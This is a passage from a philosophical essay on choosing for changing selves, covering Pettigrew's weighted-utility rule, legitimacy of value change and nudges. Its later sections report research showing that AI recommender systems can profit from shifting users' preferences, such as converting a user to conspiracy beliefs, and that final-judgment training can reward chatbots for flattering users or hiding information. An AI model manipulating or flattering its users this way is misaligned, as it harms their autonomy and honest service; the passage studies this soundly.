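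As in the marriage case, the diagonal can also overrule a preference that all the selves share. If a young self rates youth at −2 and old age at −4, and the old self rates them at +4 and +2, both prefer youth, but old age is better by the diagonal. Bykvist has a further reason not to let such agreement decide. Imagine three periods, rated like this:

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
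|---|---|---|---|
| Self in the first period | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Self in the second period | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Self in the third period | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The first and second selves both prefer the first period to the second, the second and third selves both prefer the second period to the third, and the third and first selves both prefer the third period to the first. If one period were better than another whenever the two selves concerned both preferred it, the ranking of the three periods would be circular.

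Bykvist takes into account what people feel about other times. He describes an author who finishes her great work and falls into a coma just before someone sends it off for publication. She wants nothing by then, but he thinks the fulfilment of her lifelong project still improves her life as a whole, though not any particular part of it. He leaves open how much such attitudes should count, and suggests it may depend on how long the person held them, how she came to have them, how closely her selves are connected and whether what she wanted was worth wanting.

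Moreno thinks the rows and columns are both right, because they apply to different questions. She imagines someone who owns a watch and a ring all her life, and who loves the watch when young and the ring when old. We use a row to judge how well the two objects together suit her while she is young, and a column to judge how good the ring is for her over her whole life. A stretch of time is harder to think about because a person has attitudes both towards it and during it.

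Moreno therefore distinguishes how well *off* someone is during a period (rows) from how good the period is *for* her (columns). To visit a friend when she most needed comfort, you would look for the lowest row. To decide whether adding a period would make a life better, you would look at that period's column. For the adventurer's whole life, the rows and the columns both total 9. The diagonal totals 17, and comes down to 9 only if Bykvist gives the −5 and −3 full weight when he judges the life as a whole.

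Moreno suspects that the diagonal seems right because we misread the other two numbers. Someone who loves grapes, and knows that she won't when she is old, doesn't really care whether her older self has any. If the young self's −5 for a quiet life is like this, the two selves don't really disagree, and each can decide about its own time. But if the young self truly minds that she will live quietly, Moreno sees no reason to ignore that when judging how well off the young self is.

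Her reply to Bykvist's improving life is less convincing. She imagines the young woman saying that the hope of better times made life worth living. But the young woman feels that hope while she is young, so Bykvist can count it on the diagonal if she cares about feeling it. A better test would be a girl who wants a good old age and will get one, but is sure that she won't. Counting by rows implies that the good old age already makes her better off as a girl, which is hard to believe.

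Moreno is right that some attitudes toward other times in one's life are more than idle tastes. When Ruth at 25 dreads becoming a keeper of customs, she cares about what will happen when she is 60. Even on Bykvist's view, her dread bears on how good her life is as a whole. None of the three methods settles how much it should affect her choice.

### Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution

Pettigrew proposes a rule for such choices. In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he describes himself as a corporate entity, made up of selves with different values. A group can act on its members' conflicting wishes by giving each member a share of the decision, and he thinks that a person should do the same. As Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains, the rule has two steps. First, a person works out a combined value for each outcome:

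combined value of an outcome = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

U₁ is how much the first self values the outcome and w₁ is the weight of that self, and so on for the others. The weights add up to 1. Then she uses the combined values to score her options:

value of an option = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of (how likely she now thinks the outcome is if she takes the option) × (the outcome's combined value)

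The second step uses only her present beliefs. Pettigrew thinks that if those beliefs are defensible, they already take account of what her other selves believe, whereas her present values needn't take account of what those selves value.

Aneri's choice between police work and conservation work illustrates the rule, using invented numbers. Conservation would leave her values as they are, so she rates it 7 on both her present and later values. She rates police work 3 on her present values but 8 on the values it would give her. Let w be the weight of her present values.

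| | Present values | Later values | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation work | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Police work | 3 | 8 | 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w |

Police work is the better choice only if 8 − 5w is greater than 7, that is, if w is below 0.2. If she weights the two selves equally, police work scores 5.5, so she should choose conservation.

At w = 1, the rule uses only her present values. At w = 0, it compares only how satisfied she would be in each job, as Bricker's rule does, so she would join the police for a one-point gain in satisfaction. She can also give weight to her past selves.

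So far Aneri has been certain that police work would change her. If it didn't, she would spend her career in a job worth 3. Even if she gave her present values no weight, she would have to be more than 80 per cent sure of the change before joining made sense, and if she gave them a weight of 0.1, she would have to be about 89 per cent sure.

Using an average has some mathematical support. Peitler and Schlag start from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every member of a group chooses consistently between risky prospects, that the group does too, and that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. Then the group must value outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' values. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. It also takes the group's membership as given, while Aneri's choice decides whether the police officer ever joins her group. The theorem therefore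 makes a weighted sum a natural choice for her without proving that she must use one.

### Whether one self's 8 is another's 8

The numbers for Aneri mean something only if 8 for the police officer is more than 7 for the conservation officer. A scale of value is a little like a temperature scale, in that we can change its units without changing what it measures. Suppose we multiply all the police officer's ratings by 0.9. She still prefers the same things in the same order, and she would accept the same gambles. But her 8 is now 7.2, so police work scores 3w + 7.2(1 − w), or 7.2 − 4.2w, which beats 7 only if w is below about 0.05.

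| Police work on later values | Police work wins if w is below |
|---|---|
| 7.2 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.43 |

If Aneri gives her present values a weight of 0.1, she should join the police in the second case but not in the first, even though her jobs and preferences are the same in both. The rule therefore needs a way to compare the strength of one self's values with another's.

Combining rankings and ignoring the strength of preferences causes worse problems. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions together, including that it always gives a consistent order, follows unanimous preferences and lets nobody dictate. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example in which an adult chooses between two plans for five kindergarten children. Under the first plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, those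 four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first plan, and only the strength of the children's preferences shows what is wrong with it.

Peitler and Schlag set every individual's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1, then add up the scores. One version takes the best and worst from the available options, and the other from everything possible in the setting. The method treats individuals equally, but it doesn't suit Aneri's case. If we count only the two jobs, conservation scores 1 for her as she is now, and police work scores 1 for the police officer she might become, assuming she would prefer it. This erases the small difference in satisfaction that made her choice hard. Police work then has a combined value of 1 − w and conservation has 1, so police work can't win at any weight.

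In his earlier paper on possible lives, Bykvist says that we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. If one possible self would like her life and another would dislike hers, we can tell which is better off without a common unit. But Aneri would like her life in both jobs. For such cases, Bykvist suggests comparing how strongly each self prefers her life to something she is indifferent to, but this only replaces one comparison of strengths with another.

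Pettigrew considers several solutions, some of which use fixed points or matching intervals on the selves' scales. The general idea is to find something that both selves value equally and measure the rest against it. Joining the police would presumably not change how much Aneri minds a toothache or enjoys a day with her sister. If the police officer would put up with three toothaches to keep her job, and the conservation officer with two, we have some reason to say that the police officer values her job more. This method is plausible for Aneri because most of her life would stay the same. It is less useful for someone who joins a monastery and learns to welcome pain. Bricker concedes that his own figures have a "somewhat bogus" precision, and the same is true of Aneri's. With a rough comparison, she can judge that 8 is better than 3, but probably not that it is better than 7.

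### Who sets the weights

Even with perfect comparisons, Aneri wouldn't know what w should be. Burri points out that on Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so someone who cares only about her present values is as rational as someone who gives them no weight. Almost any decision can therefore be the right one for some choice of weights, and Burri concludes that this part of the theory offers little practical guidance.

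Pettigrew is aware of this, and argues that some weights are more reasonable than others. His main suggestion is that a person should give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to her present one, because they share more of her memories and values. This keeps her from being alienated from her own decisions and from abandoning her values as soon as another set would be better satisfied. On this view, Aneri has a reason to keep w well above 0.2, since the officer would care about conformity much more than she does.

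Burri tests the suggestion on Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. In the published book, Fernando expects to want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, and closeness supports this. Burri adds Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity when she retires. Closeness supports committing her money to portraits, but Burri thinks she could reasonably give more weight to her later self, because that self's values are morally better.

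Pettigrew could accept this, as Burri says, because he doesn't claim to have listed everything that affects the weights. But then the weights depend on a judgement about which values are better, and the formula can't supply it. Fernanda would have to make that judgement using some set of values, and when she chooses, she prefers the portraits.

Fernanda's attitudes to her own values might help. Moreno notes that Pettigrew also lets the weights depend on how far a person identifies with their values at other times. Pettigrew spends three pages rejecting such higher-order attitudes as a solution. Strohmaier (2021), in another review of the book, says they deserve more space, since they come up again when Pettigrew discusses the weights. If Fernanda is a little ashamed of wanting the portraits, she has a reason of her own to favour her later self. But such attitudes can change too, and the weights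 would change with them.

### Buying back the dishes

Weights that shift as a person ages can cost her money. The best-known version of this worry concerns discounting, which is giving less weight to events further in the future. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender challenges the standard view that a rational person discounts exponentially, so that each further year reduces the weight by the same proportion.

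Suppose a woman can have something worth 10 to her next year or something worth 14 the year after. If she weights value one year ahead by 0.5 and value two years ahead by 0.25, the options are worth 5 and 3.5 to her today, so she prefers the earlier one. A year later they are worth 10 and 7, and she still prefers it. But if her weights are 0.5 and 0.4, the options are worth 5 and 5.6 today, so she prefers the later one. A year later they are worth 10 and 7, so she prefers the earlier one instead. Someone could charge her a fee today to swap the earlier option for the later one, and another fee a year later to swap back, leaving her with the option she started with and less money.

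Weights based on psychological closeness can easily have this effect, because people don't change at a steady rate. A woman might change little for ten years and then change greatly in the year she has a child. The philosopher Arif Ahmed used this kind of exploitation to object to Parfit's view that people may care less about future selves with whom they are less connected.

Changing values can cause such losses too. Suppose Ruth's grandmother leaves her a set of dishes, worth £10 to her by her values at 25 and £300 by her values at 60. At each age, she gives her current values a weight of 0.9 and her values at the other age a weight of 0.1.

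| | Value of the dishes to Ruth | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| At 25 | 0.9 × £10 + 0.1 × £300 = £39 | Sells them to a dealer for £50 |
| At 60 | 0.1 × £10 + 0.9 × £300 = £271 | Buys them back for £200 |

She has the dishes again and is £150 poorer. If she had always weighted the two ages equally, the dishes would have been worth £155 to her at both ages, and she would have refused the dealer's offer of £50.

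Pettigrew denies that being open to exploitation makes a person irrational, and he has a point. If one woman sold the dishes and a stranger bought them, the dealer would make the same profit, and nobody would call either woman irrational. But Pettigrew can't rely too heavily on this comparison, because he wants Ruth to treat her selves as members of one group, and the group has lost £150 it could have kept. Equal weights would prevent the loss, but she would have to give an ideal she dreads as much weight as the one she lives by. She might reasonably accept losing £150 to avoid that.

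### Giving weight to values one rejects

Giving weight to values one thinks are wrong need not be incoherent, since people do something similar for others. A trustee can manage an estate according to the wishes of a family whose tastes he finds dreadful, and a committee member can carry out a decision she voted against. They don't have to adopt the values they serve, only to think that the people who hold them have a claim. Ruth at 25 could think that the woman of 60 has a claim without coming to like the feasts.

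A decent trustee will refuse to do some things, however, and averaging can recommend them anyway. Suppose a woman who hates bigotry expects that she will come to share her new neighbours' contempt for foreigners. She can sign an irrevocable pledge to a party that persecutes foreigners. The pledge is worth −10 by her present values and +100 by her later ones. If she gives her later values a weight of only 0.1, the average is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 100 = 1, so by this method she should sign. However small the positive weight on her later values, they can outweigh her present ones if they are strong enough.

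She can avoid this by giving the bigot a weight of zero, which Pettigrew's formula allows. Her reason would be that the bigot's values are wrong, however close or distant that self is. So she has to decide which of her selves to include before she averages, using either values she already holds or some standard other than the average. Bykvist's suggestion that the worth of what people want might affect its weight has the same consequence.

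Ruth's case is easier, because at 25 she dreads the life of custom without thinking it wicked. She can give a little weight to the values she would hold at 60, and sometimes that is enough to change what she should do. Suppose that writing to her cousins twice a year is half a point worse for her by her present values, and that having them at her table would be worth 6 points to her at 60. The letters are worth writing if her present values get less than about 0.92 of the total weight. By moving abroad for good she would gain more now but lose more later, and whether she should go could depend on a weight that she has no exact way to choose.

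## Judging a change of values by how it came about

To weigh her values at 25 against her values at 60, Ruth has to measure both on one scale. She could avoid this by asking whether family life or a persistent preacher would lead her to love tradition. If the preacher would, she might reject the change even at 60, once somebody told her how it had happened.

Ammann calls a change of values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever values resulted. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where it describes how a government gets and uses its power. An elected government can therefore pass bad laws and still be legitimate. She looks at the process because a change of values also changes the standards the person judges by, which makes it unclear how anyone could show that the new values are better or worse. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

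### Three people who come to love jazz

Daniel dozes off when a jazz-loving friend takes him to a concert. He suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles to pay attention at first but ends up loving jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz, and its leaders use psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make her love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts offering videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, reads books about jazz and goes to concerts all the time.

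All three end up with the same value, so its worth can't explain why most people would want to prevent Elsa's change but not Daniel's. Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination, or how far people direct the change themselves, and to their ability to correct course by slowing, stopping or redirecting it. Daniel acted on his own hunch and could have given up in any week. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend the first meeting, but from then on the cult exploited her psychological make-up, leaving her unable to decide freely whether to continue.

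Finley's case is harder. Nobody stopped Finley from closing the app, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz. The company designed its system more to make money than to broaden anyone's horizons, and such systems can be habit-forming. Ammann thinks the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. There is some evidence that platforms affect people in ways they don't choose. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering what users saw shifted the emotions they expressed. It also cites a study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result is about lasting values, so they make Finley's story believable but don't show how often such changes happen.

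Some changes satisfy one criterion and not the other. A woman who commits herself to a year in a convent that nobody may leave early has directed the change but can't correct it. One reader objected to Ammann that a change can be worth making even if stopping halfway would be dangerous, like crossing a hanging bridge. Ammann concedes that her standard excludes some good changes. By that standard, for instance, nobody should press a button that would make everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She accepts this because she fears much worse would happen without the restriction. Forgoing the button would be a great loss if it would really end all wars, but anyone who could build it could presumably also build one that made everyone obedient.

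The standard also helps distinguish a woman learning to appreciate wine from a man learning the teachings of a sect, a problem Callard's account left open. She can drop the course after a dull month, whereas he may find it very hard to leave if the sect has cut him off from his friends and treats every doubt as a failing. We can see this difference without first deciding whether wine or the teachings deserve to be valued. But if the man reads the sect's critics, is free to go and stays anyway, his change is legitimate even if the teachings are worthless.

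Someone can also acquire a good value in a bad way. Suppose the police break up the cult and Elsa still loves jazz. The cult wronged her, but she needn't throw away her records. She can listen with nobody watching and find out whether she still cares about the music. If she keeps loving it for years when she could easily have stopped, her reasons for trusting that love no longer depend on what the cult did. So a person doesn't have to undo a change just because it was illegitimate.

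### Autonomy and personal history

Philosophers who write about autonomy, or being the author of one's own life, have faced a similar question. As Pettigrew explains, Kant thought that an autonomous person's preferences must come only from her own will. Later accounts mostly allow outside influences, provided the person endorses her preferences when she reflects on them. But what she endorses can change along with her preferences, so these accounts need to specify when she must endorse them. If it is enough to endorse them while she has them, an addict may count as autonomous, and so would Elsa. If she must have endorsed them beforehand, many parents wouldn't count, because they didn't endorse their current preferences before they had children.

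Historical accounts focus instead on how the person's preferences changed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it. She must also be minimally rational, and her ability to reflect must not have been impaired. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire once she considered how she came to have it. Daniel passes both versions. Elsa fails the original one because the drugs and the pressure impaired her ability to reflect. Finley's result depends on how Finley would react to learning how the system chose the videos, since some people wouldn't mind and others would feel used.

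Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives less weight to how the person would react. He imagines two talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because, after long reflection, she has come to value philosophy above nearly everything else. Beth has other interests and publishes less. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he secretly has brainwashers replace her values with Ann's. Beth is delighted with her new priorities, and the more she reflects, the more firmly she endorses them. Mele thinks Ann holds these values autonomously but Beth doesn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values, and she can't now shed the ones they gave her.

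A value can have a troubling history even if nobody tampered with the person's mind. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls a preference adaptive if a person has unconsciously adjusted it to fit what she can get. He distinguishes such preferences from those people acquire by learning or by deliberately training themselves to want less. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options change. If someone lowered the branch, the fox would probably want the grapes again. A man who came to prefer the town after living in both the town and the country is less likely to change his mind every time he moves.

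Suppose a woman's family refused to send her to school, and she says she never cared for books. She may pass Christman's test if she looks back without resentment. It is also unclear whether anyone bypassed her ability to assess her values, as the brainwashers did with Beth. Elster's account best explains why her indifference is worrying, because the indifference seems to depend on what her family allowed and not on anything she knows about books.

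But the same account covers people whose values we have less reason to doubt. A dancer who loses the use of her legs may gradually come to care more about composing, without noticing that she is adjusting. It would be insulting to tell her that she doesn't really value her music. It is better to treat an adaptive history as a reason to give people the options they lacked and see what they do. If the first woman gets a library card and a teacher and still doesn't care for books, we have much less reason to doubt that her indifference is real.

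### Whether the standard is itself a present value

Anyone who judges a change by whether the person directed it must already value self-direction. Ruth does at 25, so the standard can look like a restatement of her love of independence. At twelve she would have said that a good daughter takes her values from her parents, and that people go wrong by choosing their own. A loyal member of Elsa's cult might think that people have to surrender their judgement to learn what matters. If each of them has a different idea of a good process, judging by the process seems to leave them disagreeing about which process is good.

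A defender can reply that Ruth can judge from her present values without favouring them. At 25 she can approve of a process knowing that it may lead her to give up independence, much as a voter can support an election that her party may lose. But this settles disagreements only between selves who approve of the same process, and Ruth at twelve would still object.

Another argument for the ability to correct course doesn't depend on liking independence. The cult could probably have used the same methods to make Elsa love accordion music or hate jazz, so her love of jazz is no evidence that jazz is any good. Daniel would probably have stopped listening if jazz had kept boring him, so the fact that he continued is at least some evidence that it has something to offer. Even a girl who prizes obedience has a reason to care about this difference. She presumably wants to trust her parents because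 they are wise, and if they had raised her to trust them however foolish they were, her trust would be no evidence of their wisdom.

This argument supports Ammann's second criterion better than her first, since someone could follow all of a teacher's instructions and still be able to leave if the teaching proved worthless. It also assumes that some values are better supported than others. If preferring the flat to the feasts is only a matter of taste, Ruth can't be right or wrong about it. In that case, a manipulative preacher would still wrong her by pushing her towards the feasts, but she would have less reason to distrust her enjoyment of them afterwards.

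### Whether a child can be said to direct her upbringing

Daniel already had values when he decided to give jazz another chance, but a newborn has no earlier self who could agree to anything, and her parents begin to shape her values long before she can. If a legitimate change has to be self-determined, it seems no upbringing could be legitimate. Daniel's change would be in doubt too, because he probably owed some of his curiosity to his parents. Pettigrew (2022) notes in *Nudging for changing selves* that most liberals today accept that nobody can be the sole author of her own ends. A person chooses some of her ends on the basis of others, and at some point she has to rely on ends that came from her family, friends or society.

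Saying that the child will be grateful later doesn't help much, because a girl whose parents successfully raise her to value obedience will probably be grateful that they did, and so will a girl raised to value independence.

Mele's idea of bypassing suggests a better reply. The brainwashers bypassed abilities that Beth already had, but a baby can't yet assess her values, so her parents have nothing to bypass. Their influence should be judged by whether they help her develop that ability and leave her able to use it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended a related idea in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). He argued that adults must protect some of a child's rights until she is old enough to exercise them, and that parents can violate these rights in advance by closing off too many of her future options. On this view, a child must be able to correct course by the time she is grown,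 even if she can't at five.

By this standard, Ruth's parents did nothing wrong just by teaching her obedience, since by 25 she had questioned it and moved out. Suppose she had a sister, and their parents kept the sister out of school, let her have no friends and beat her for asking why. That upbringing would be illegitimate even if the sister were obedient and content at 60.

No upbringing is neutral, and parents who prize obedience may rightly object that this includes teaching a child to question things. Even a child who never sees a feast is less likely to grow up loving feasts. Since parents can't avoid influencing their children, the standard requires them to leave children room to revise their values. Reasonable people will disagree about how much room is enough. Ammann's account is unfinished here, since she says she still wants to test it on parenting and education.

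### Nudges and later gratitude

Governments also influence what people choose, and sometimes what they value. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others or making them much harder to choose. In Pettigrew's example, a civil servant designing a library cafeteria's menu lists the healthy dishes at the top, because people tend to choose what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein mostly want nudges to help people achieve ends they already have, such as a long and healthy life.

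Under the "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is acceptable if the person nudged would be glad of it afterwards, supposing she had the relevant evidence, plenty of time to think and no irrational habits of thought. Nobody has to actually ask her. Pettigrew adds that the question should be whether she would be glad that somebody nudged her, and not only whether she would be glad of her choice. Some people would rather make their own mistakes, and they could be glad of a choice but resent being nudged towards it.

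Paul and Sunstein worry that a nudge can change the values by which the person later judges it. In Pettigrew's example of this, the government nudges a man to adopt a child, although he prefers to remain childless. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test of whether he approves of it afterwards. In Pettigrew's earlier version, officials use subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, and the man is still glad after he finds out. Telling a friend that she'll be glad she did something has the same weakness as this test, because doing it may change the values by which she judges it.

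One could instead require the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it. This rules out the man's adoption, since he would have objected beforehand. But Pettigrew describes a second man for whom this requirement gives the wrong answer. The numbers represent how much each man values each life.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| First man, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
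| First man, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| Second man, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Second man, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |

If either man doesn't adopt, his values stay as they were. The second man prefers being a parent both before and after adopting, so he would welcome the nudge at both times. But he would end up with a life he values at 12, when he could have had one he valued at 120.

Pettigrew's solution is to keep asking at both times, but to use a weighted combination of the person's values over time rather than only their current values. Suppose that each man, before deciding, gives his present values three quarters of the weight and his later values one quarter. For the second man, becoming a parent then scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is below 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the first man, it scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, which is above 12. He will also favour parenthood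 after he adopts, as long as he then gives most weight to his new values, so the nudge is legitimate.

This result is surprising because the first man's case made the original test look too permissive. With these numbers, he could block the nudge only by giving his present values more than about 97 per cent of the weight. Pettigrew stresses that the standard would be hard to meet in practice because officials would need to know what weights people give to their other selves. If someone hasn't settled on any weights, officials would need strong evidence that he would choose ones that favour the nudge. Pettigrew thinks that without this limit a government could shape its citizens' ends, which would be an abuse of power like putting party propaganda in schools.

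His objection to propaganda concerns who does the influencing and how much power they have, which the weighted sum leaves out. A leaflet and a subliminal message that led to the same adoption would get the same score, unless the man minded the method. So even if the sum correctly identifies which life would be better for him, we need a separate argument that the government may push him towards it.

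### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Officials nudge people deliberately, but a recommendation system or an AI assistant can change what its users want as a side effect of being designed to please them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this with a formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They point out that researchers who try to make AI systems act as people want usually assume that what people want stays fixed.

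In their model, the system acts at each time step, and its action can change both the world and the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how he evaluates things. Each state of mind has its own scores for the system's actions, so the same action can have several scores, and the designer has to decide which to count.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone at each step. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his ordinary state if the system stops showing them.

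| | System shows videos | System leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's score | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob's score | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the designer adds up how Bob feels about each action when it happens. The first videos score −100, because ordinary Bob hates them, but after that he is a convert and each new batch scores 100. Over n steps, the totals are

- always showing videos: −100 + 100 × (n − 1)
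- always leaving him alone: 10 × n

After two steps, leaving him alone leads by 20 to 0. After three, the videos lead by 100 to 30, and after ten by 800 to 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore do best by converting Bob, although nobody designed it to spread conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. A system that uses this rule and plans far enough ahead will move him to the second state if his average score there would be higher than the best average he could have in the first.

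Making the system more short-sighted would protect Bob but cause other problems. People tend to click on sensational headlines and then trust the site less. A system that plans only one step ahead will keep offering such headlines, while one that plans further ahead can account for the loss of trust. YouTube tried planning further ahead partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues answer the objection that Bob should score becoming a conspiracy theorist far below −100 if it is really so bad for him. They say that converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep making their scores more extreme forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that ordinary Bob's points are worth the same as converted Bob's. Aneri faced the same difficulty in comparing two careers.

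### Eight rules for an assistant

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores count, and try them on several cases besides Bob's. In one, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could push him into it, but he would then hate being a poet. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to while she is tired, but once she has more energy, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired.

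| Rule | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | The person's at each step | Shows videos | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final | The person's at the end | Shows videos | Pushes him until the last step | Nudges her |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Natural change | Those he would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
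| No influence | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how he changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Short-sighted | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | Those of one state of mind that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unanimous | Every state of mind he could reach must find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

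The initial rule protects Bob only because he starts out as his ordinary self. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one, and would have converted him back if he had stopped believing the theories. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that took a patient's first opinions as its standard might keep encouraging unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

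The final rule has the opposite fault, because it ignores what a person thought before the system influenced him. Carroll and colleagues think this rule resembles a common way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and developers train the chatbot to produce the kind those people prefer. This can reward a chatbot for flattering people or hiding information from them, since only their opinion at the end counts.

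Under the privileged rule, a designer could pick ordinary Bob and energetic Diana and get the answer many people would want. But he would need some other reason for those picks, and an assistant that served ambitious Derek would still make him miserable. The unanimous rule and the ban on influence do no harm in any of the three cases, but they would never get Diana off the sofa. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be much use. They use small invented cases and assume that the system knows exactly what people want, so they show that the rules can fail but not how often they would.

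Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so if a system ought to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the right answer in both cases. The difference could lie in the resulting values, since exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories aren't. It could also lie in how the change comes about. Diana meets both of Ammann's criteria if she set up the trainer herself, told it to ignore her excuses and can cancel it whenever she likes, but she meets neither if her insurance company installed it and she can't turn it off. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model can't directly score the way their own preferences change, and suggest that allowing this might help to capture which influences are legitimate.

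### Kidney patients and changed answers

To judge whether a change of values was legitimate, we first have to know that the values changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary kidney patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they had drunk and whether they had committed violent crimes. People judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

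On average, these people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when there were strong considerations on both sides. The researchers also used each person's answers in a session to build a simple statistical model of how that person decided. The models agreed slightly less the more time separated the sessions (a correlation of −0.12). The researchers then sorted people by how steady their answers and models were.

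| Answers to repeated pairs | Model of how they decided | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | They relied on fewer features of the patients |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | They also relied on fewer, but had started with more |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | They went on using many features |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | They used many features and kept changing how much each one mattered |

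The researchers trained AI models to predict people's choices. A model trained on one person's answers was wrong about 16 percentage points more often for the last group than for the first. For the last group, models trained on one session's answers also usually became less accurate as the sessions went on.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers aren't just random, because people changed them more often on pairs they found difficult. But the researchers measured difficulty by how evenly a person's priorities seemed to balance. Someone with fixed priorities who sometimes made careless mistakes would also make most of them on closely balanced pairs, so the pattern doesn't rule out random error.

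The people who came to use fewer features are just as hard to interpret. They may have been getting tired, in which case an AI system should probably ignore the change. Or they may have been working out what they thought was important, in which case it should follow their later answers. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone don't show which happened, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. Two weeks of choices about imaginary patients can't show much about a change like Ruth's, which took decades. But even a complete record of what she chose at 25 and at 60 would not show whether a preacher had worn her down in between.

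### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran proposed in 2026 to judge an AI system by how it changes people over time. They think such systems can't avoid influencing people, and that influence isn't bad in itself. They criticise the unanimous rule because a system that followed it would often do nothing. In their proposal, the system tries to increase a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within limits on how it may change her. The changes should rest on accurate beliefs and not on manipulation, leave her values coherent, leave her more able to act for herself, and be ones she endorses on reflection.

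Kanwal and Tran express some of these limits mathematically. For coherence, they distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and general values, and require that

the sum, over all times t, of γ<sup>t</sup> × D<sub>t</sub> ≤ ε

D<sub>t</sub> is how much these layers conflict at time t, γ sets the weight given to later conflicts, and ε is the most total conflict the system may allow. Suppose a man works to support his family, and his assistant keeps finding him extra shifts until he hardly sees his family. His practical goal now conflicts with the commitment it was meant to serve, so D<sub>t</sub> rises, and the assistant should help him reconsider the shifts.

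The person also mustn't be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by her values at the end. This limit has the same weakness as the final rule. Converted Bob is happy with how things turned out, and if the videos changed all the layers of his values together, those layers needn't conflict either. He would have to rely on the limits concerning manipulation and accurate beliefs.

Somebody also has to choose ε. If it is too low, an assistant may never be able to suggest anything that would unsettle its user, even if she would benefit, and if it is too high, the limit won't protect her. The user is the obvious person to choose it, but the assistant can influence how much she is willing to change.

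## Where moral reflection starts and how far the start decides its result

Even if nobody ever manipulated Ruth and she could have changed course at any age, she still needs somewhere to start when she works out what she thinks is right. Most moral philosophers would use reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It starts from the moral judgements a person already holds, so it may matter a great deal whether Ruth reflects at 10, 25 or 60.

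### Working back and forth

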